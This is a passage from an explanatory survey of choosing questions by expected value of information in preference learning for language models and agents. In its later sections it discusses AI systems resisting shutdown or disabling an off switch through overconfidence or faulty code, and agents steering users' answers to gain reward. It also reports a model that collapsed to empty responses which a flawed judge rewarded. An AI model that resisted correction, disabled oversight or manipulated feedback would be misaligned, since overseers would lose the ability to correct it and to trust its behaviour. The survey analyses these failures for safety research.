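In principle, EVOI applies here too. The decision is which language model to release, and the utility is how good its responses will be. But valuing a comparison exactly would again mean retraining the model for each possible answer. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs, each with two possible answers, so choosing the best pair would take 240 training runs. Doing this for 200,000 prompts would take 48 million runs.

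Researchers therefore use scores that need no retraining. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several. Active Preference Learning (APL) uses how varied the model's responses are and how confidently it prefers one to another. ActiveDPO uses gradients, and BAL-PM combines reducible uncertainty about preferences with variety among the prompts. The disagreement between reward predictors that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 is another such score. Some measure how uncertain an answer is and others how strongly it would affect training, but none measures how much it would improve the released model.

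### A tenth of the labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues reported a large saving in human labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026). They started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a Google language model, that had not yet had any RLHF. They trained it on 200,000 prompts about subjects such as coding, science and summarising, and kept 1,000 others for the final evaluation.

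A reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements, compared the responses in place of people. It scored both responses to each prompt, and a random draw with Bradley-Terry probabilities then picked the preferred one, so the lower-scoring response sometimes won.

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Offline RLHF** collects every choice on responses from the original model, then trains the reward model, then the language model.
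- **Periodic RLHF** collects 25,600 choices at a time and retrains both models after each round, so later rounds use responses from a better model.
- **Online RLHF** makes a small update to both models after every 64 choices. It generates 16 responses to each prompt and asks about two of them at random.
- **Information-directed exploration** trains in much the same way as online RLHF but selects which two of the 16 responses to ask about.

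That selection requires a measure of how uncertain the reward estimates are. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. The heads start from different random weights and learn from the same choices. Each head predicts the probability that a person would prefer one response to another, and the method selects the pair for which the 100 predictions have the highest variance.

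Like BALD, this rule favours pairs on which the heads disagree over pairs that they all consider evenly matched.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and a choice between them would show which reading people consider correct.

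With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. The two methods also differ in how they train, so query choice accounts for only part of this saving. Comparing information-directed exploration with online RLHF isolates the effect of query choice. In the plotted win rates, online RLHF does much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration does best. Choosing the pairs therefore helped, but Asghari and colleagues quantified only the combined saving from query choice and training method.

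Online training has several advantages unrelated to how the pairs for labeling are chosen. After each batch of 64 choices, the updated reward model also ranks 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, and the language model learns from the best and worst response to each prompt without any new labels. Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped the sudden loss of performance seen in earlier online methods. The heads are larger than the simple output layer used in the other three methods, but a larger layer didn't improve those methods.

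The paper also mentions a 1,000-fold saving, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n choices,

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where a and b are constants estimated separately for each method. Extended far enough, the curves predict that information-directed exploration with a million choices would match offline RLHF with a billion. A billion choices is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment. For the projection to hold, offline RLHF would have to need roughly 150 times as many choices for every tenfold increase in the other method's, across a range where nobody has tested either. The measured saving is about tenfold.

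The simulator that supplied the choices also judged the final responses, which weakens the evaluation because a method that learned the simulator's quirks would score higher.

### Random choice holds its own

A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less encouraging result. The researchers tested APL in online DPO with four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The training data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, with 10,000 examples for each. The judges supplying the labels ranged from DeBERTa, a small and rather weak reward model, to GPT-5.

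The version of APL they used works in two steps. It first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the model could plausibly write many different things. From those prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. DPO has no separate reward model, but it implies a reward for each response y to a prompt x:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

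Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is a constant. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely.

Both steps can choose uninformative queries. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems are possible, even if the model knows what the reader likes. And a large difference in implicit reward means that the model is already confident which response is better. In DPO, the size of the update from a label is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. If the model is 95% sure and right 95% of the time, the average update is proportional to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, compared with 0.5 for a pair it considers evenly matched. Large differences are therefore a good guide only if the model is often confidently wrong.

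The table shows some of the results. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The change in accuracy is in percentage points, averaged over seven standard tests of general ability.

| Data, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama 3B, GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
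| Harmlessness, Qwen 1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen 7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Llama 3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, model and judge, and APL had the higher rate in the other ten. In five of those ten, APL led by three percentage points or less. In the other five, the win rate under random choice varied widely between the three runs, which suggests that some of those runs failed badly.

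Oh and colleagues call these failures collapse. In one case, the average response from Gemma trained with the safety-focused Beaver judge fell from 206 characters at the start to 4 after 300 steps. By step 500 every sampled response was empty, yet the model's win rate was above 70% because the judge rewarded empty responses. A developer watching only the win rate would have seen steady progress.

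APL did prevent this on the harmlessness data. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma's accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random choice and hardly changed under APL. With DeBERTa as the judge, it fell by 12.4 points under random choice and 0.4 points under APL. But on the instruction-following data with the DeBERTa judge, Llama collapsed under APL and not under random choice. APL is at best a partial safeguard against a bad judge, and a better judge would be a more direct remedy.

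Selecting queries and updating the model also took longer with APL, at 181 seconds per round compared with 9 seconds for random choice. The three extra minutes rarely brought any improvement here, though they might be worthwhile if they halved the number of labels needed.

### How both results can hold

The two experiments used different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline RLHF, while the random choice that APL failed to beat was already online, using responses from the current model. Oh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for their result. The current model's responses tend to be relevant to what it needs to learn, whichever pairs the developers ask about, and modern models learn so much before this stage that they need only slight adjustment.

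The scores also measure different things. The variance across 100 heads estimates how much there is still to learn about a person's choice. Response entropy and implicit reward come from a single model, and neither separates uncertainty that more labels could reduce from harmless variety.

A label can also influence more of the training when there is a reward model. In Asghari and colleagues' method, each label improves a reward model that then scores thousands of other responses, while in DPO a label directly affects only the training on its own pair. Scale may also matter, since one experiment had up to 200,000 choices and the other had 10,000 examples per dataset. Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

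*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) provides some evidence about which of these differences matters. It uses DPO on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, as in Oh and colleagues' tests, but measures uncertainty with several reward models, as Asghari and colleagues did. The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selects the response it scores highest. AERO sends the prompts on which the reward models disagree most to the judge. The reward models label the remaining prompts, and the language model trains on both kinds of label. The reward models train only on the judge's labels, so that they don't learn from their own guesses.

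In the most relevant test, Singhal and colleagues compared choosing prompts for the judge by divided votes with choosing them at random, keeping everything else the same, including the share of prompts sent. Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing by divided votes gave a higher average win rate at every number of labels. Good query choice can therefore help small models trained with DPO, which suggests that the measure of uncertainty is an important difference. It may not be the only one, because AERO also has reward models that apply what they learn from one label to other prompts.

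The savings were moderate. On AlpacaEval 2, a test that uses a separate judge and corrects for response length, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with AERO reached a 44.4% win rate with 18,300 labels. SEA, an earlier method that also uses several reward models, needed 27,300 labels for the same result. Plain online DPO reached 40.5% with 38,400. These figures come from single runs. With the smallest Llama model, AERO used about 40% fewer labels than SEA, but the final scores were too close for Singhal and colleagues to declare a winner. The training labels came from a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question, which makes each label more reliable than a person's would be.

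AERO is more closely tied to the decision than most methods, because its reward models vote on which response is best. But like Filstroff and colleagues' rule, the votes don't measure how much better that response is, so AERO can still send a prompt to the judge when all 20 responses are excellent and differ only in style. Asghari and colleagues' variance has the same limitation, since it gives equal weight to common and rare prompts, and to trivial and dangerous mistakes. AERO, APL and Asghari and colleagues' method don't compute EVOI, so these experiments don't show how much EVOI would save.

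### Useful pairs and useful answers

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine rules for choosing pairs of responses, testing each rule on the same prompts. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, and a rule selected two of them. A language model then judged which was better, scoring both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The researchers used the judged pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains in points out of 100. The DPO column is an average over four tests, including mathematics and instruction-following.

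| Rule | Pair selected | Responses judged per prompt | Gain from DPO | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | best of four and one of the others | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | two that may each be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | a safe favourite and its strongest rival | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
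| MaxMin | best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | one from a large model, one from a small model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | one likely to be best, one likely to be worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest plausible difference in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

InfoMax, the rule most like uncertainty sampling, did worse than random choice for DPO. For the reward model, it beat random choice by 1.9 points, just short of the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. DTS and MaxMinLCB were designed to find the best response and did, but a pair of excellent responses gives DPO little contrast to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB select one good response and one poor one. DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

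DeltaQwen had the highest DPO score without using any judgements. It pairs a response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. A pair can therefore be valuable for training even when asking which response is better has an EVOI of zero because the answer is already certain. A developer short of human time should use such pairs without asking for labels and save the questions for pairs where the answer is in doubt. AERO divides its prompts in roughly this way.

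DeltaQwen did much worse than random choice for training a reward model, and its results dropped when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two similar training methods. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best under all three methods.

Choosing response pairs that differ greatly in quality can also be a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* that a pair with an obvious winner is of little use once the model has learned to prefer that kind of response. Their method, DOTA, estimates how much each prompt would change the current model and generates responses only for the most promising prompts. It reduced the computation needed to about a third with no loss of quality, but it didn't save human effort, because a reward model supplied the labels.

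Models rather than people supplied the labels in all the 2026 experiments described so far. This makes large comparisons affordable, but it shows only how many simulated answers a rule can save.

### Paying for information with reward

An online learner also has to decide how much quality to give up in order to learn. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, put both aims in one formula. In each round t, the learner picks the policy π that maximises

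$$\mathbb{E}_t[V_\pi]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,I_t^{\pi}(\chi;\,D)$$

V_π is the reward the policy would collect. The second term is the information that the resulting data D, including the person's preference, would provide about χ, the part of the environment to be learned. The constant λ sets how much reward a unit of information is worth.

Suppose λ is 0.2, so each unit of information is worth 0.1. A familiar policy has an expected reward of 6.0 and would provide 0.1 units of information, for a total of 6.01. An unfamiliar policy has an expected reward of 5.9 and would provide 2 units, for a total of 6.1, so the learner tries the unfamiliar one. After a few rounds, there is less left to learn about the unfamiliar policy, so the second term shrinks and the learner goes back to the policy with the higher expected reward.

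Qi and colleagues prove a limit on the total reward lost through not knowing the best policy from the start. For a problem with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the expected loss is at most on the order of

$$H^2\sqrt{SAT}$$

The bound on the average loss per episode therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. A language model has far too many possible states for this bound to be useful, so Qi and colleagues also prove one for a simplified copy of the environment that groups similar possibilities together.

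These results show that learning from preferences need not require an impractical number of labels, but the bound doesn't predict how many labels a particular company would save. The formula also treats all information about χ as equally valuable. EVOI would calculate the value of each piece of information from the decisions it might change, whereas here somebody has to set that value through λ.

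*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is, instead of assuming the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cautions that many selection rules rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

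### Asking the user instead

Language models can also ask clarifying questions while they are in use. The value of an answer is much easier to estimate than the value of a training label, because comparing what the assistant would do with and without the answer only requires adding it to the conversation, not retraining the model.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, choose questions by expected information gain. In a game of 20 Questions about a famous person, their method proceeds as follows:

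1. The language model proposes a varied list of people who fit the answers so far.
2. A second check removes anyone who contradicts an earlier answer. Even good models often suggest such people, and do so more as the conversation gets longer.
3. The model proposes several questions.
4. The method asks the question with the highest expected information gain about the person's identity, computed like the BALD score.

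Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with two questions. "Is this person European?" provides 0.80 units of information, because knowing the person's identity reduces the entropy of the answer from 0.97 to 0.17. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal provides only 0.01 units, because knowing the identity reduces the entropy only from 0.89 to 0.88. The model can't predict, for example, which of the two Barack Obama prefers.

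This method raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with prompting a model to ask good questions. The rate more than doubled in over half of the set-ups and never fell. Information gain suits this game unusually well because the goal is to find out the answer. Choudhury and colleagues also found smaller but noticeable improvements when the model had to recommend films.

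Some of the information an assistant could ask for may not help with its task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their value-based assistant with a version that differed only in choosing questions by information gain. On ambiguous questions, using GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version and a simple entropy threshold gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-based assistant. In the household planning test, with no example users to learn from, the value-based assistant satisfied about as many preferences as one that always asked, but used one-eleventh as many questions.

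Models with reasoning effort set above a low level asked for very few clarifications, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they had understood the request.

### Measuring what a question adds

These estimates assume that the assistant will use the answer well. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether it does. In the paper's example, an agent has to choose between two flights with different arrival times, so asking about the user's deadline helps.

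During training, their system stops at some point h in a conversation and continues from there in two ways, several times each. In one, it asks for a particular piece of information z, such as the deadline. In the other, it lets the agent carry on as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference in average results:

$$g_\pi(h,z)=Q^{\pi}(h,z)-V^{\pi}(h)$$

A small model called the controller learns to predict how much, given the agent's current policy, asking a question would change expected utility compared with letting the agent proceed. When the agent is in use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

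Classical EVOI assumes an ideal decision-maker, for whom free information is never harmful. The value here depends on how the actual agent behaves, so it can be negative if the agent tends to misuse the answer. It also changes as the agent improves. Suppose an untrained agent books the right flight 50% of the time on its own and 80% of the time after hearing the deadline, so the question is worth 30 percentage points. Training might teach the agent to ask about deadlines itself, raising those rates to 78% and 85%, and a prompt from the controller would then be worth only 7 points. The system therefore keeps collecting new comparisons throughout training.

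With an underlying model of 4 billion parameters, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings across four benchmarks. In a travel-planning test, it beat the strongest alternative by 13.2 percentage points. Continuing to update the controller worked better than freezing it in all six settings where the researchers compared the two. One of the alternatives, a threshold rule based on estimated value of information, raised the untrained model's travel score from 26.7% to 49.2%, but lowered its score on another task from the same benchmark from 49.1% to 39.0%. Using an estimate of value can therefore produce worse results than using no estimate when it is wrong about what the agent would do.

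CLEAT needs an environment that can replay the same conversation with the same hidden goal. This is simple with a simulated user but impossible with a real one, who would remember the earlier questions.

Related systems reward good questions in other ways. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) compares two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. One earned reward only for its final answer, and the other also earned reward for each clarification that recovered the missing fact. They asked questions about equally often, but only the second consistently gave better answers after asking. The effect was smaller at 7 billion parameters. Counting questions is therefore a poor way to tell whether an assistant has learned to clarify.

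A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) presents a module for software tasks that accounts for both how much a missing fact affects success and whether a user could realistically supply it. The 8-billion-parameter module matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

EVOI is undefined for conversations that have no later task or decision by which to value an answer. An interviewer recording an oral history, for example, may have no particular decision in mind.

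One way around this is to use a language model to judge which facts are worth pursuing. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, tested this on 11 models, using 142 short arguments and 71 possible interview purposes. The models' judgements agreed when an argument clearly matched the purpose but otherwise often differed, and most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.2 and 0.6. For an interview about opposing collectivism, three models rated a remark about multi-party government as almost certainly worth pursuing, while all three Qwen models rated it as almost certainly not worth pursuing. When no decision is stated, the choice of questions may depend as much on which model the developer uses as on the person being interviewed.

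## What goes wrong when the learner misjudges the people it asks?

A learner computes EVOI from its own beliefs about what people want and how they answer. If those beliefs are wrong, it may ask useless questions or stop asking too soon, with no sign of a problem in its own calculations.

### Overconfidence and the off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person veto it. Let U be the action's value to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A person who knows U and chooses well allows the action only when U is positive. The gain from letting them decide is therefore

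$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This is the EVOI of learning whether the action would do good or harm. Suppose the robot believes that U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. With a veto, the person blocks the harmful case, so the expected value is 9 and the gain is 5. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is harmless:

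| Robot's probability of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of letting the person decide | Gain | Error rate above which the robot does better by acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The figures in the last column allow for human error, assuming that the person approves harmful actions as often as they block good ones. A robot that estimates a 10% chance of harm should defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time. If it estimates a 0.1% chance, it should override anyone who is wrong more than once in 200 decisions.

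Sometimes that is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But the robot's confidence is a problem when it is unjustified. If the true chance of harm is 10% and the robot has ruled harm out, it acts without asking and loses 5 on average compared with deferring. It also has no reason to investigate, because it calculates an EVOI of zero for every question about harm.

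In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can have the same effect as overconfidence. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine works towards a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the agent considers both equally likely. In 10% of cases, a mistake in the code reverses a sign, so the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

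The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where θ is 1, the result is −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected result is negative. Giving the agent the option to shut down when told to doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects no benefit from using it.

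Hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown orders raises the expected result to 0.9, but only if the agent cannot avoid the situations in which the order would take effect. Carey also tried rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward made it shut down even when its code was correct. A reward equal to what it expected to lose by shutting down worked when avoiding the button carried a small penalty, but failed when avoiding it brought a small benefit.

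### Does deference end as confidence grows?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that an agent's uncertainty about what people want gives it only a temporary reason to defer. An agent can learn about people by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it gets no further information from their veto. If it foresees this, it may already prefer to disable its off switch, finish learning and then act on what it learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since the person's veto is the only source of information in their game.

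Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute for general readers, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. An agent can therefore have many questions for people and still be certain about what they most need to correct.

One reply is that an agent which has correctly learned what people want has no need to defer. If U really is 10, a veto can only be a mistake. On this view, the danger comes from starting beliefs that rule out the truth, so designers should give some probability to every preference people might have. But designers want an off switch because they may have got those beliefs wrong. Carey argues that nobody can expect to get every assumption and approximation in a complex system right, and recommends a shutdown mechanism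 that depends only on one small, carefully checked part.

Another reply is to give the agent doubts that no observation could settle. This fails because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in passing, an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one. Its remaining doubts therefore give it no reason to ask.

The objection therefore shows that uncertainty should not be the only safeguard. It is a weaker objection to choosing questions by EVOI, because a learner with reasonable beliefs still asks better questions that way while it has something to learn.

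Even an uncertain agent may not defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that the proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent should expect to make mistakes. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also rationally refuse free information, because it might mislead them.

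Neth's other concern is that the assistant may mishear the answer. Suppose an assistant believes that a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the assistant always understands the answer. If it would confuse "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better by booking without asking.

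*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind will accept shutdown if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. Neither is likely to hold all the time. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a broader limit for a class of environments in which an agent can shut down or can tamper with its own reward. No single reward function can make an agent that maximises it meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment in the class.

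For an ordinary classifier or recommender, a less drastic safeguard is to spend part of the budget on random questions and compare the answers with the learner's predictions. If the learner was 99% sure of answers that were right only 80% of the time, its EVOI estimates are unreliable too. Carey discusses a related proposal from Milli and colleagues, in which an agent obeys orders for a fixed period and then checks whether its model predicts them. Both checks catch only the kinds of error they test for.

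### Wrong assumptions about answers

A learner can also become overconfident by trusting people's answers too much. In many response models, a reliability parameter β multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, as γ did for choices from a shortlist. Setting β = 1 gives the standard formula. The learner in the earlier example considered it equally likely that a user values A two units above B or one unit below it. When the user picks A, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 77% if the learner assumes β = 1, but to 99.3% if it assumes β = 5. If the user's true β is 1 and they prefer B by one unit, they still pick A 27% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 5 then becomes almost certain of the wrong answer and calculates little value in asking again.

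A learner that assumes the wrong β also misestimates the size of people's preferences. If people pick A over B 73% of the time, A is worth one unit more than B when β is 1, and two units more when β is 0.5. Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in reward. A learner that needs the difference itself must measure people's reliability separately, for example with comparisons where the true difference is known.

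Reliability varies between people too, yet most systems treat all answers as if one person had given them. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points to three well-known language-model projects that did this even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23–37% of the time. It also cites several earlier studies that found learned rewards are highly sensitive to wrong assumptions about how people answer.

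People may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose half of a chatbot's users value detailed replies two units above short ones, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each kind of reply then wins half of the comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the answers rates the two kinds as equally good, and more answers only reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. The model never assigns any value to asking a user which kind they want.

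*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by giving each user a hidden variable z. A neural network takes a few of the user's comparisons and estimates a probability distribution over z, and the reward model then scores each response given z. The learner can choose further questions to narrow down z. In simulated control tasks, this let it adapt to a new user with far fewer queries. On language data with conflicting preferences, the method predicted preferences 10–25% better than existing methods. It needs several answers from the same person, so developers must record who gave each answer.

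### Choosing whom to ask

If people differ in reliability, the learner can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), the learner is given each person's reliability parameter β and uses value of information to pick the person whose answer is expected to leave the smallest error in its reward estimate.

The most reliable person is often not the best one to ask. Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but not whether the difference is 0.2 or 3 units. Someone who never makes mistakes will pick A either way, so their answer provides no information. Someone with β = 1 picks A 55% of the time if the difference is 0.2 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so their answer provides about 0.18 bits.

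Freedman and colleagues give an example in which this size matters to a decision. A system recommends conferences to a student, and each conference offers a different mix of papers:

| | Application papers | Benchmark papers | Theory papers | Average relevance if application papers score 8 | Average relevance if they score 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |

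In both cases, benchmark papers score 5, theory papers score 1, and the three kinds of paper rank in the same order, but the better recommendation is ICLR in one case and ICML in the other. A perfectly reliable professor who only compares kinds of paper would give the same answers in both cases, so the learner could never tell which conference to recommend. A less reliable professor's mistakes would provide evidence about the size of the gap between scores.

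The method from Freedman and colleagues plans several steps ahead, rather than just one, when deciding whether to recommend a conference or ask a particular professor. On 20 simulated versions of the problem, it earned more reward than systems that gathered answers for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. It also learned the most accurate relevance scores. When it could choose only when to ask, and a random professor answered, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

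The systems with fixed schedules were a weak baseline because they always asked a professor with β = 0.01, who ranks a paper scoring 8 above one scoring 1 only about 52% of the time. Freedman and colleagues also assume that all the professors share the same values, so the method can identify the most informative person to ask but cannot determine whose preferences should count.

### Drawing conclusions from hand-picked questions

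A learner that chooses its questions also gets an unrepresentative set of answers. Suppose 10 of 100 messages are hard to classify, and a classifier gets 40% of the hard messages and 5% of the others wrong. Its error rate on all 100 is 8.5%. If half of the labelled messages are hard, its error rate on the labelled messages is 22.5%.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by giving less weight to examples that were more likely to be chosen. For a pool of N examples and M labels, the weight of the m-th label is

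$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

where q_m is the probability with which the learner chose that example from those still unlabelled. With only one label, the formula reduces to 1/(Nq). In the example, each hard message has a 5% chance of being chosen, and each of the others has about 0.56%. Their weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and the weighted error rate averages 0.5 × 0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 5% = 8.5%, as it should.

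The correction works fully only if every unlabelled example has some chance of being selected. A learner that always picks the top-scoring example breaks this condition. To meet it, the learner can sometimes pick at random, or sample examples with probabilities that rise with their scores.

Removing the bias improved the training of linear regression models but slightly harmed most of the neural networks tested, even though it made the error estimates more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the harm to a second bias in the opposite direction. A large network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error underestimates its error on new examples. Choosing hard examples makes the measured error too high, so the two biases partly cancel. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) notes that this applies when overfitting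 is substantial.

Whether to correct the training data therefore depends on the model. David MacKay argued in 1992 that a Bayesian learner can ignore how it chose its examples, but Farquhar and colleagues reply that this assumes its model is correct. The case for correction is stronger when people use the labels to measure how well a finished model works. If the model did not train on those labels, overfitting does not offset the bias from choosing which examples to label, so leaving out the correction would make the model look worse than it is.

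### Information per second

A learner can also misjudge how much effort a question takes. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of teaching a classifier which words have a positive meaning. A person can label one word, pick the most positive or negative word from a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end.

They timed real participants, keeping data from 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. For a list of n words, the average time in seconds was well described by

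$$t_{\text{pick}}=4.01+0.63\,n,\qquad t_{\text{rank}}=-0.32+4.41\,n$$

They then simulated the answers from existing ratings of the words. The last column of the table is the time per query multiplied by the number of queries needed.

| Query | Seconds per query | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words and label the choice | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
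| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer queries than labelling but took only about 42% less time. Picking took slightly less total time than ranking, even though it needed more than twice as many queries.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues choose the query type and list length that maximise expected information per second. For picking, this rate was highest with three words, and learning took longer with lists of ten than with lists of three. For ranking, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the longest list they considered. Choosing queries by this rate cut learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning from labels alone.

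The best choice depends heavily on how long people take to answer. With different assumed response times, picking from two words was best. The simulation also leaves out fatigue, which could matter when each ranking of ten words takes about 44 seconds. The rate gives all information equal weight. Ranking four words has a higher rate than picking from four, yet picking reached 75% accuracy slightly sooner.

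Dividing a question's EVOI by the time it takes to answer helps the learner use a fixed amount of a person's attention well. Suppose one question is worth 3 and takes 30 seconds, while another is worth 1 and takes 5. If the learner has 30 seconds and several questions like the second whose values add up, it should ask six of those for a total of 6. If it can ask only one question and the person's time matters little, it should ask the first. To decide when to stop, the learner still has to subtract the value of the person's attention from the EVOI.

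### Steering the answers

Every remedy so far assumes that the learner has an incentive to get accurate answers. But an agent whose reward depends on what people tell it may gain more from some answers than from others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that earns reward when a user enters a secret password correctly, and so has an incentive to give the user the password while supposedly asking for it.

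Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Pursuing banking earns a reward of 10 and pursuing medicine earns 1, each measured by its own goal. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents would say:

| What the child believes | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents would give the same answer, with even odds of either career | None | Uninfluenceable |
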